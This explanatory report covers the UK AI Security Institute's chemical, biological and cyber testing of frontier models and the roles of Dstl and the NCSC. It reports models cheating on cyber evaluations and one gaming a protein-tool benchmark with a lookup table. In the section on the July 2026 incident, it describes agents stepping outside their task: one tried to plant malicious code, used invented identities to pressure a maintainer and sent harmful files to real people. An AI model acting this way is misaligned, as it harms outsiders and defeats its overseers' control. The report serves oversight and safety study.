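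Chemists from Porton Down might do much better than a typical PhD holder on the questions that matter most for weapons, so a model that beats the PhD holder could still know less than the chemists. AISI has not said whether any Dstl staff answered the questions. An intelligence analyst could also advise on whom to compare the model with. If the people trying to build a weapon mostly have undergraduate degrees, a PhD-level baseline is too high.

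In May 2024, AISI measured whether a model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct and whether it completed a task (AISI, 2024). An AI model graded some of the responses, and where necessary AISI compared its grades with those of human graders on a sample.

Longer answers are harder to mark. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, sets out a way to test how well models help scientists with tasks such as planning an experiment. AISI later had an automated judge score models' written laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant that something essential was missing. AISI then tried out selected instructions in a laboratory to check that the scores were realistic, but did not say whose laboratory it used. Many laboratories could run such a check on a harmless proxy, but very few in Britain could lawfully run one on a real chemical or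 biological weapon, and Porton Down is the best known of them.

Cyber scores can also mislead because a model can cheat, completing a task without the skill that the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone with long experience of breaking into networks would be well placed to tell an inventive attack from a shortcut that works only in the test.

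### What a score means

In 2024 AISI hoped to settle much of this in advance. It had begun to identify capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that should trigger some action, and wanted to decide which test results would count as crossing each one. A useful threshold would correspond to an obstacle in the risk model, such as the third stage in the example. Intelligence could then show whether anyone has got that far and how likely the police or MI5 would be to stop them, and therefore how much it matters if a model removes that obstacle.

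In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first being that it does not define acceptable harms and risk thresholds. AISI may have secret thresholds. It acknowledged in the Trends Report that it measures models against thresholds that developers set for themselves.

Thresholds also involve a political choice. A weapons scientist might estimate that a model raises the chance of success from 2.5% to 8.1%, and an analyst might estimate how many people will try. Someone must still decide whether the country should accept that risk in return for the model's benefits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted the government to make such decisions, for which it answers to Parliament.

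### The three tiers of 2024

Testers often have little time with a model before its release, so in 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. It would start with quick, automated tests and move to slower ones if the results were worrying or surprising.

| Tier | Methods | Time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light (automated) | Automated tests across many areas | A few days for the tests; 1–2 weeks including checks and reporting | None: this is the first look at a model |
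| 2. Standard | Tailored elicitation, new ways of attacking the model, some expert red teaming | 1–2 weeks | Tier 1 suggests that the model is more capable than earlier ones in an area of concern |
| 3. Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks | A large jump in capability, or worrying findings in tier 2 |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) designed and approved its experiments, and drafted its reports, before it began work on a new model. Anyone with secret expertise would therefore have to contribute to tier 1 before then. In the higher tiers, experts question the model themselves and can follow up a suspicious answer without writing down why it is suspicious. AISI described its red teamers as "threat-experts", which could mean Dstl scientists, former police officers or academics.

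If the automated tests in tier 1 miss the real obstacle, a model like B in the example might get an unremarkable score, and the experts who could recognise the danger would never examine it. AISI listed such false negatives in the lower tiers among its open questions.

AISI called the tiers a work in progress that represented its "ideal end state". In May 2025, it described a similar approach to cyber testing, with rapid automated tests and deeper probing by experts, but did not name any tiers. The list of methods in its December 2025 Trends Report does not include tiers either. AISI may have dropped them or may still use them internally.

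### Whether only governments can do this work

The government's claim in 2023 that only governments can run national security evaluations is hard to reconcile with the work private organisations have done. AISI relied on them from the start. Before the summit at Bletchley Park, Trail of Bits, a private firm, broke down each stage of a cyber-attack into tasks, such as finding a flaw or extracting stolen data, and compared AI models with experts on each task. The firm had in effect written much of a risk model on a national security subject, and AISI published a summary of the work. Another company, Faculty AI, helped AISI test safeguards and got round some of them immediately.

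The Trail of Bits study relied on expert judgement and had no comparison group of people working without AI, a serious weakness that secret knowledge would not have fixed. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute again sought outside help, offering a bounty for new ways of testing dangerous capabilities.

Developers can also recruit many experts of their own. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a set of 750 biology tasks with more than 19,000 marking criteria, to which 173 scientists and 453 expert reviewers contributed. But the tasks measure how useful models are for legitimate research, so they are not evidence that OpenAI could judge which stage of a weapons project is the main obstacle.

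Uplift studies do not need a government to run them either. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks over eight weeks. The study tested whether models' high scores on written tests translate into help with real laboratory work, which could not be learned from classified records of old weapons programmes.

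Private testers lack a way to check their tasks against what states know. Active Site chose tasks that represent foundational laboratory skills, but published science may not show whether weapons projects fail because they lack those skills or for some other reason. In the three-stage example, a private tester could measure a model's help perfectly at every stage and still overestimate the danger fivefold.

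This is a good reason to involve people with secret knowledge, but they need not work for the state. Governments already clear some employees of private defence companies to see secret material, and could also clear staff at AI developers or private evaluators. State knowledge may also be a poor guide to new threats. People in past weapons programmes worked without AI, often with government funding, and a novice using a chatbot may get stuck at different steps.

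The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a better argument in the same 2023 paper, which was that outsiders could not verify the results of developers' tests on their own models. This argument does not depend on secrets. Three years later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of independent verification among the UK's ten gaps. A tester without security clearance could help fill that gap if the developers did not control its work.

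## Chemical and biological tests and the part played by defence scientists

In May 2024, AISI published its first chemistry and biology results. Experts had privately written more than 600 questions on dual-use knowledge, which AISI put to five models already in public use. Several of the models, which AISI did not name, answered about as well as people with PhD-level training.

Those five models are long out of date. Even in 2024, the result showed only that they knew a lot of science, because answering questions takes no laboratory skill. AISI did not name the experts who wrote the questions. It had more than 30 technical researchers for all its subjects, according to its progress report of the same day, so it probably needed outside help to write 600 questions in two sciences. Dstl employs people who could have helped, but so do universities and biotech companies.

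### Knowledge and troubleshooting

For the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology. The questions covered general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and troubleshooting failed experiments. In a separate test, AISI gave models photographs of the kind a confused beginner might send, such as a petri dish or an equipment reading. In each case, AISI compared the models with human experts.

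| Test | Experts' score | Best models by late 2025 | First model ahead of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% better than the experts, or about 61% of the marks | Early 2024 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | "Quickly catching up" | No date given |
| Troubleshooting questions | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Almost 90% better than the experts, or a little over 80% of the marks in biology | Mid-2024 |
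| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Better than the experts | Mid-2025 |

AISI gave the models' lead in relative terms, which can make it sound larger than it is. If experts score 38%, a model that does 60% better scores about 61%. AI models marked the troubleshooting answers, and AISI was still working on how to check the quality of that marking.

AISI's public results are much more detailed for biology than for chemistry. In its opening summary, AISI grouped the two together and described models as far ahead of PhD-level experts on some topics, but the detailed results support this mainly for biology. The longer tests it described, in which models planned laboratory work, were also biological. Porton Down is best known for its work on chemical weapons, so the public results are least detailed on the subject where Dstl's knowledge would probably matter most.

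AISI also gave models tools such as web search and tested them on design work that biologists do on a computer before an experiment. The models could find the genetic sequences they needed in online databases, even from fairly vague instructions, but struggled to put a complete design together.

### Novices writing instructions

AISI's strongest published evidence of uplift comes from a study in which non-experts wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for a virology task. One group used frontier models and the other used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect was large even at the lower end.

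AISI found that models multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance itself rose by a smaller factor, although Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely". Suppose 20% of the internet group had succeeded. Their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the odds with a model would be 0.25 × 4.7 = 1.175, or a 54% chance. People with a model would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the figure would be 1.6. AISI published neither the two success rates nor the number of participants alongside the odds, so readers can't work out the real increase.

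Transformer added that AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory. But in the laboratory AISI checked protocols that models had written, and it did not report that the novices carried out their own. A person who can write good instructions may still contaminate a sample or misread an instrument.

### Novices in the laboratory

AISI has also run its own laboratory studies but has published only a brief description of the results. It reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (lab work with chemicals or biological material) when they have a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rate for a group without a model, so the published results do not yet measure uplift. The link between heavier use and success is also hard to interpret, because the most determined participants may have both asked more questions and worked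 harder in the lab.

The Active Site trial is much better documented. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. In the trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals should not have held the AI group back much. The researchers used materials that did not cause disease and kept the tasks separate.

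The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimated that such a trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to more than two and a half times that rate.

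Other measures in the trial pointed to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AISI had found that heavier use of a model went with greater success, but Hong and colleagues did not find this in the one task where they could check.

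These results differ greatly from those of the written tests. One of the trial's authors, in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recalled that OpenAI's o3, which people in the trial could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggested that novices may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong, whereas the people who write test questions already know the right terms. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

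The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since then, so its results are a poor guide to what a novice could do with a model today. Hong and colleagues warned against treating them as an estimate of the worst case. Even a repeat with the latest models would leave out most of what an attack involves. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate tasks into one project, hide what they were doing or make anything capable of causing harm. No ethical experiment could test all of that. When the UK government announced the Trends Report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, it similarly described AISI's results as controlled tests and ruled out reading them as an assessment of real-world risks.

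### Specialised biological tools

AISI's newest biological work, from October 2026, concerns specialised AI tools that scientists use to design proteins and other molecules. Some developers of these tools publish a paper but keep the software private, partly to prevent misuse. That precaution is less effective if an AI agent can rebuild the tool from the paper.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four leading models and three tools. For each attempt, an agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and the original training data, but no internet access. It could read either the whole paper on the tool or just the abstract, and the researchers ran three attempts under each condition. They scored the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it measured what agents could do by themselves, not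 uplift.

The simplest tool designs molecules, and its developer has never released the software. All four models matched it, averaging between 99% and 102%, whether they worked from the paper or the abstract. On a tool that designs protein sequences, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the paper and 101% with the abstract, while the other models averaged between 68% and 92%. No model clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on it by returning known structures from a lookup table instead of generating them. Claude Opus 5's best attempt scored 60%, but nearly all its structures lacked a feature found in almost all of the original tool's structures. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

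A score above 100% does not mean that an agent made a better tool. The researchers tested only one narrow function of each tool, and the agents focused on raising that score. The models may also have seen the two public tools during training, and the researchers found moderate evidence that they had memorised some of the code. Someone trying to copy a private tool might also lack the data used to train it. Still, the agents needed only the abstract to copy the tool whose software is private, which suggests that developers cannot rely on withholding details to protect a simple tool.

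On the same day, AISI published a post about another safeguard, removing risky data before training a model that anyone will be able to download. Its findings match those of Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but left them largely as good on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. However, further training on the missing data restored the lost ability, and this cost about $80 in computing time even for the largest models. These computer tests did not show whether better predictions would help anyone in a laboratory.

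### Dstl and the published studies

Peter Kyle's February 2025 letter is the best evidence that Dstl helps to assess models' scientific abilities, but he did not link Dstl to any particular test. The Trends Report describes AISI's chemistry and biology tests without mentioning Dstl.

The study on rebuilding biological tools has eleven authors, who all work for AISI or for SecureBio, an American non-profit organisation. SecureBio's part as a private partner in this research on biological misuse is therefore clearly documented.

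The Active Site trial is linked to AISI through Alex Anwyl-Irvine, who sat on the trial's advisory board and whom AISI lists among the contributors to the Trends Report. Hong and colleagues thanked staff at six AI and technology companies and at RAND, SecureBio and Johns Hopkins University for help with the trial, but did not thank Dstl. They consulted national security experts, but listed the board's members without their employers, so the acknowledgements don't show whether any of them had worked for a defence laboratory.

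In the United States, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a state laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, has publicly reported work of this kind. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot study in which Los Alamos volunteers with no experience of biology laboratories attempted a common but complex procedure. Some used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others used only the internet. The study was too small to show much about uplift. Hong and colleagues described the earlier hands-on studies, including this one and AISI's, as small, short or both.

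Secrecy is an obvious explanation for Dstl's lack of credits on tests about weapons, but it is less convincing when the task is harmless, because Los Alamos openly published a study of that kind. British practice may be more cautious. Dstl may also give advice that does not merit authorship, or work mostly on tests that AISI does not publish. Either of the last two explanations would fit Kyle's letter, and these studies do not show which is more likely.

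Checking answers to openly harmful requests would be a natural job for Dstl. AISI told The Star that it had got models to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. In the Trends Report, AISI said its experts needed 10 minutes to find an attack that got past one model's safeguards across a range of requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. AISI warned that the answers a model gives are not necessarily accurate or usable by a novice. Dstl's scientists could judge both points, but perhaps the weapons inspectors on AISI's own staff could too.

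Dstl could also help with chemistry. In the job notice that named Dstl experience as an advantage, the AI Security Institute listed virologists and bacteriologists among its chemical and biological team but no chemists, though the list was informal and the team may well have some. AISI also expected the new researcher to use expert review and, where appropriate, "external wet-lab collaborations" to find out whether a model's success on a computer carries over to real experiments. Porton Down could be one of these collaborators, but AISI did not name any.

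### Results that AISI does not publish

By late November 2026, only two posts in AISI's online list carried the label "Chem-Bio", both from 26 October. This count understates the total because some older posts on the subject lack the label. During 2026 AISI published separate posts on the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, but its list has no similar post on a newly released model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons.

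The more closely a test matches the work of making a real weapon, the more publishing its details would help someone make one. A realistic question might reveal which problem an attacker has to solve. The marking guide would contain the solution, and AISI couldn't take it back once people had copied it. If a Dstl scientist had used classified knowledge to write the questions, the law on official secrets could also prevent publication.

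Researchers take some of these precautions even with harmless tasks. Active Site's advisory board considered the ethical risks of publishing the trial and had to authorise publication. AISI hoped to release more of its own laboratory results.

The published studies are therefore a skewed sample of AISI's work. They mostly cover general science questions, harmless laboratory tasks and tools with legitimate uses, which university scientists can assess without secret knowledge. Dstl's expertise is most valuable for the tests that AISI has most reason to withhold, so nobody can judge from the published studies how much that expertise helps.

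## Cyber tests and the part played by the National Cyber Security Centre

AISI publishes far more about models' hacking skills than about their knowledge of weapons, and it has named the NCSC as a contributor to specific cyber tests. The NCSC's role is therefore easier to trace than Dstl's, although AISI usually describes it in only a phrase or two.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

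The simpler of AISI's two main cyber tests is the capture-the-flag challenge, a format from hacking contests. The tester hides a "flag", usually a short string of text, in a computer system with a weakness, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. Software can check the answer at once, so AISI can run many challenges several times each. AISI sorts the challenges into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

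Each challenge tests particular skills in isolation. An intruder in a real company has to move between computers and use what they find early on in later steps. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate real ones. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploring it to controlling all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation with operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery.

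A long attack can fail at any step, so small gains in skill can make a large difference on a range. Suppose a model succeeds at each of 32 steps 95% of the time and gets one try at each. Its chance of completing them all is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19%. If the model improves to 98% per step, that chance rises to about 52%, although its score on separate challenges rises by only three percentage points. In real runs, a failed step matters less because the model can retry it. The number of retries depends partly on the model's token budget. In April 2026, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, compared with 2.5 million for the two easier levels of capture-the-flag challenge.

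In both kinds of test the model works alone. They show what it can do without human help, and neither is an uplift study.

### Results from 2023 to summer 2026

According to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*, a summary of AISI's Trends Report, models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. By 2025, they had also completed expert-level challenges that previously required a decade of experience. AISI based the report on models released up to October 2025, so the figures are now more than a year old.

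AISI also estimates a "time horizon" for cyber work, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that models can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that in February 2026 AISI shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At the first rate the horizon grows nearly threefold a year, and at the second nearly sixfold. Newer models then exceeded both trends. The estimates come from what AISI calls a narrow set of tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and AISI has since found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

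Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its evaluation six days later. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones. Over ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the office computers that lead to the industrial ones, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

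OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the ranges. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both when AISI tested it in May. The table shows how quickly models caught up with the ranges, including Zero Energy, a harder range on which AISI published results in December.

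| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None | April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 2026 |
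| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

The first two ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network because nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its claim about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker could already reach.

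Some sceptics thought even this level of concern excessive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is fair evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence about the models' skill, because the public used GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, while AISI tests models with some of them off.

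Safeguards are less reassuring for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the narrower gap persisted, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, between August and November of that year. This projection is based on two models, and progress may be less regular. Also in July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

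### Zero Energy

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls it the institute's hardest range to date. Its designers gave it stronger security than The Last Ones and did not build in a route for an attacker to find.

The range has separate corporate, management and research systems, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. The models started with a network connection but no passwords, and AISI gave them only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research systems. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

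GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An attacker with access to such a model without its safeguards could afford to try attacking many networks.

AISI listed many reasons for caution. No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI had switched off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

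That error makes it hard to say how difficult Zero Energy was. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. All three models came from OpenAI. AISI expected to test models from other companies later, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out that its access to new models had been under threat that autumn.

Irregular, a private evaluator, had reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On separate challenges, the model's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks but only 52% in evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The two findings can both be right, since the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. The evasion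 score also suggests why the missing security team matters, because a model that is only moderately good at avoiding detection might do much worse on a network where someone is looking for intruders.

### What the NCSC adds to the tests

AISI's December announcement says it built its harder ranges "in consultation with" the NCSC. Zorz adds that AISI built the Zero Energy range with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the NCSC helped review the range's security architecture, or how its defences fit together. This is the clearest public evidence that the NCSC has informed a particular test. Previously, the most specific statement was that the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research had worked with AISI on attack scenarios.

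Such a review matters because, if the designers of a range make a mistake that no competent company would make, a model can succeed without showing that real companies are in danger. The NCSC advises organisations on their defences and helps them after attacks, so its staff should know what good security looks like and where it tends to fail. The configuration error still got through, but public accounts don't show whether the NCSC examined the finished network or only its design, so the error is poor evidence about the quality of its review.

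The NCSC would not have needed state secrets to help with these tests. It publishes much of what it knows about defending networks, and private firms such as SpecterOps test network defences commercially. Secret intelligence might have been more useful in deciding which kinds of attacker and company to imitate, but AISI has not said that it used any.

After the Mythos Preview evaluation, AISI planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy has stronger defences but does not respond to attacks in real time. The NCSC could help AISI add those responses, because it sees how real security teams notice intruders and how long they take to act.

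In September 2025 the two organisations also published a joint post on flaws in safeguards. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. The post explored how far similar methods could work when someone finds a way round a model's safeguards. It did not measure any model's skill at hacking.

### From test results to warnings and repairs

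The NCSC also acts on AISI's findings. On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risk for all organisations. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates quickly. The NCSC must have known the result before publication to respond the same day.

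In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries, including the NCSC, urged organisations to reduce their exposure to attack, update software faster, deal with old systems, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for incidents. Forensic Control (2026) observed that most of these priorities resemble the requirements of Cyber Essentials, the certification scheme that the NCSC already ran. AISI recommended the same scheme after testing Mythos Preview. This conventional advice suits the threat because a model that exploits known weaknesses has fewer to exploit once organisations fix them, and test results give organisations a reason to act sooner.

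The NCSC also issues its own threat assessments. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed. Such a forecast needs evidence about attackers' intentions as well as models' abilities. AISI can supply evidence only about abilities, and intelligence reporting is an obvious source of evidence about intentions.

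The third visible part of the NCSC's work is using frontier models for defence. On 31 March 2026, AISI published a post on joint work with the NCSC about how defenders could use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers (AISI, 2026). The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a team from the NCSC and the science department, then led a trial with AISI. Over a month, staff at nine government organisations used models to search their own software code for weaknesses (Intertek, *Putting frontier AI to the test*, 2026). They did not attack any networks.

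The Cabinet Office said that by October two government pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities. The trial at the nine organisations was probably one of these pilots. The figure is weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities an attacker could have exploited, but the pilots used models on real government systems rather than on a simulated range.

In principle, these roles complement each other. The NCSC learns from real incidents how attackers work, which helps AISI design realistic ranges. The results then help the NCSC decide how urgently to warn people and which defences to try. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes part of this exchange, in which AISI's findings inform its everyday dealings with national security partners.

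The arrangement also makes the two bodies' conclusions less independent than they look. When the NCSC warns of a step change and cites Zero Energy, it relies on a test whose design it helped to review. When AISI and the NCSC publish the same message on the same day, they are presenting the same piece of evidence. Irregular's work is useful partly because it comes from outside this relationship, though Irregular has also worked with AISI.

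### GCHQ beyond the NCSC

No public account of these tests credits GCHQ staff outside the NCSC with writing challenges, building cyber ranges or interpreting scores. Those staff could have provided some of the help credited to the NCSC.

GCHQ's experience of breaking into networks would be most useful after a model had finished an attack. Its specialists could say whether a technique was new, whether it would work outside the range and whether a hostile state already used it. AISI had more reason to ask these questions about Zero Energy than about earlier ranges, because the models found attack routes that nobody had planted.

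Models could also discover previously unknown flaws in commercial software during a test. The government would then have to decide whether to tell the maker, as GCHQ does with flaws its own staff find. It is not known whether GCHQ has any say over flaws found in AISI's tests.

### The incident of July and August 2026

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests because agents had acted against real people during a comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one, held between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, gives the fullest account. Seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of them agents took 19 actions outside the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

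In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to real people. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases it was people's vigilance that prevented harm, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

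Models went outside the task in 10 of 122 attempts, about 8%, but the rate differed widely between them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 attempts, taking two actions. The other nine attempts were therefore by Mythos 5, which made 43, giving it a rate of about 21%. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online.

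AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. Developers' filters against cyber misuse were off so that AISI could measure the models' full ability. The agents were trying to finish a hard task, and errors in the instructions sometimes made it seem impossible by the intended route. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI could not tell to what extent they understood that their targets were real.

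AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary. AISI's staff had no system designed to watch an evaluation as it ran, so they discovered the problem through general security monitoring on 28 July, up to three days after it began. They stopped all the attempts within about an hour of finding it.

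Other organisations had similar incidents that summer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three, which it attributed to a set-up mistake in an outside company's test environment. Reuters reported that Anthropic suspended external cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks and resumed it by 31 August. AISI's case differed because the internet access was intentional.

### The changes before testing resumed

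By 1 October AISI had made the three changes it had promised before restarting its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

| Area | Before the incident | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open in this evaluation | Finer controls on what agents can reach; staff must justify giving access |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring, which found the problem afterwards | Monitoring during the evaluation that can flag or block actions outside the task |
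| Design of evaluations | Relied partly on models staying within the task | Limits set in advance on what a misbehaving model could do; checks that the task is correct and solvable |

AISI also worked on how its staff make decisions about risk during evaluations. This work may matter as much as the technical controls, because the open internet access resulted from a decision that nobody revisited in time.

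The AI Security Institute called this work a first phase and said it could resume most evaluations, which implies that some remained on hold. In August it had also promised to check past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and was arranging an independent review by METR. By late October it had published a further study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, but its list of posts did not yet include METR's review.

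The danger continued after Mythos 5. Three days before AISI announced the restart, it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Clearer instructions might reduce such behaviour, but they would be a weak defence on their own. In November's *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ, advised testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommended limiting agents' permissions and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. AISI had similarly concluded in August that containment should not depend on the model behaving well.

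In its August post, AISI mentioned the NCSC only as a source of advice for other organisations. In its October update, AISI credited the NCSC with support but did not specify whether NCSC staff designed controls, tested them or commented on AISI's plans. The public record therefore shows that the NCSC helped repair a testing environment, but not whether it had examined that environment beforehand.

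Even a thorough earlier review might not have prevented the incident. Much of the NCSC's advice is about keeping intruders out of a network, but in this case AISI ran the dangerous software itself and gave it a way to reach the outside world. AISI decides how to run its own evaluations, so the NCSC's expertise protects the public only as far as AISI asks for it and acts on it.

During the incident, one agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, which put information connected with a private test on an open website. The agents did not break into AISI's other systems, and AISI did not report losing any classified or commercially confidential material. But if a future range contained secret knowledge from GCHQ or the NCSC, an agent with similar freedom could disclose it without leaving the environment its testers had set up.

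## How developers give access and how the testing channel is protected

AISI can test an unreleased commercial model only if the developer agrees, because it cannot compel a company to hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that Parliament would have to legislate to change that. In August the government was considering a legal requirement for testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. AISI, however, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

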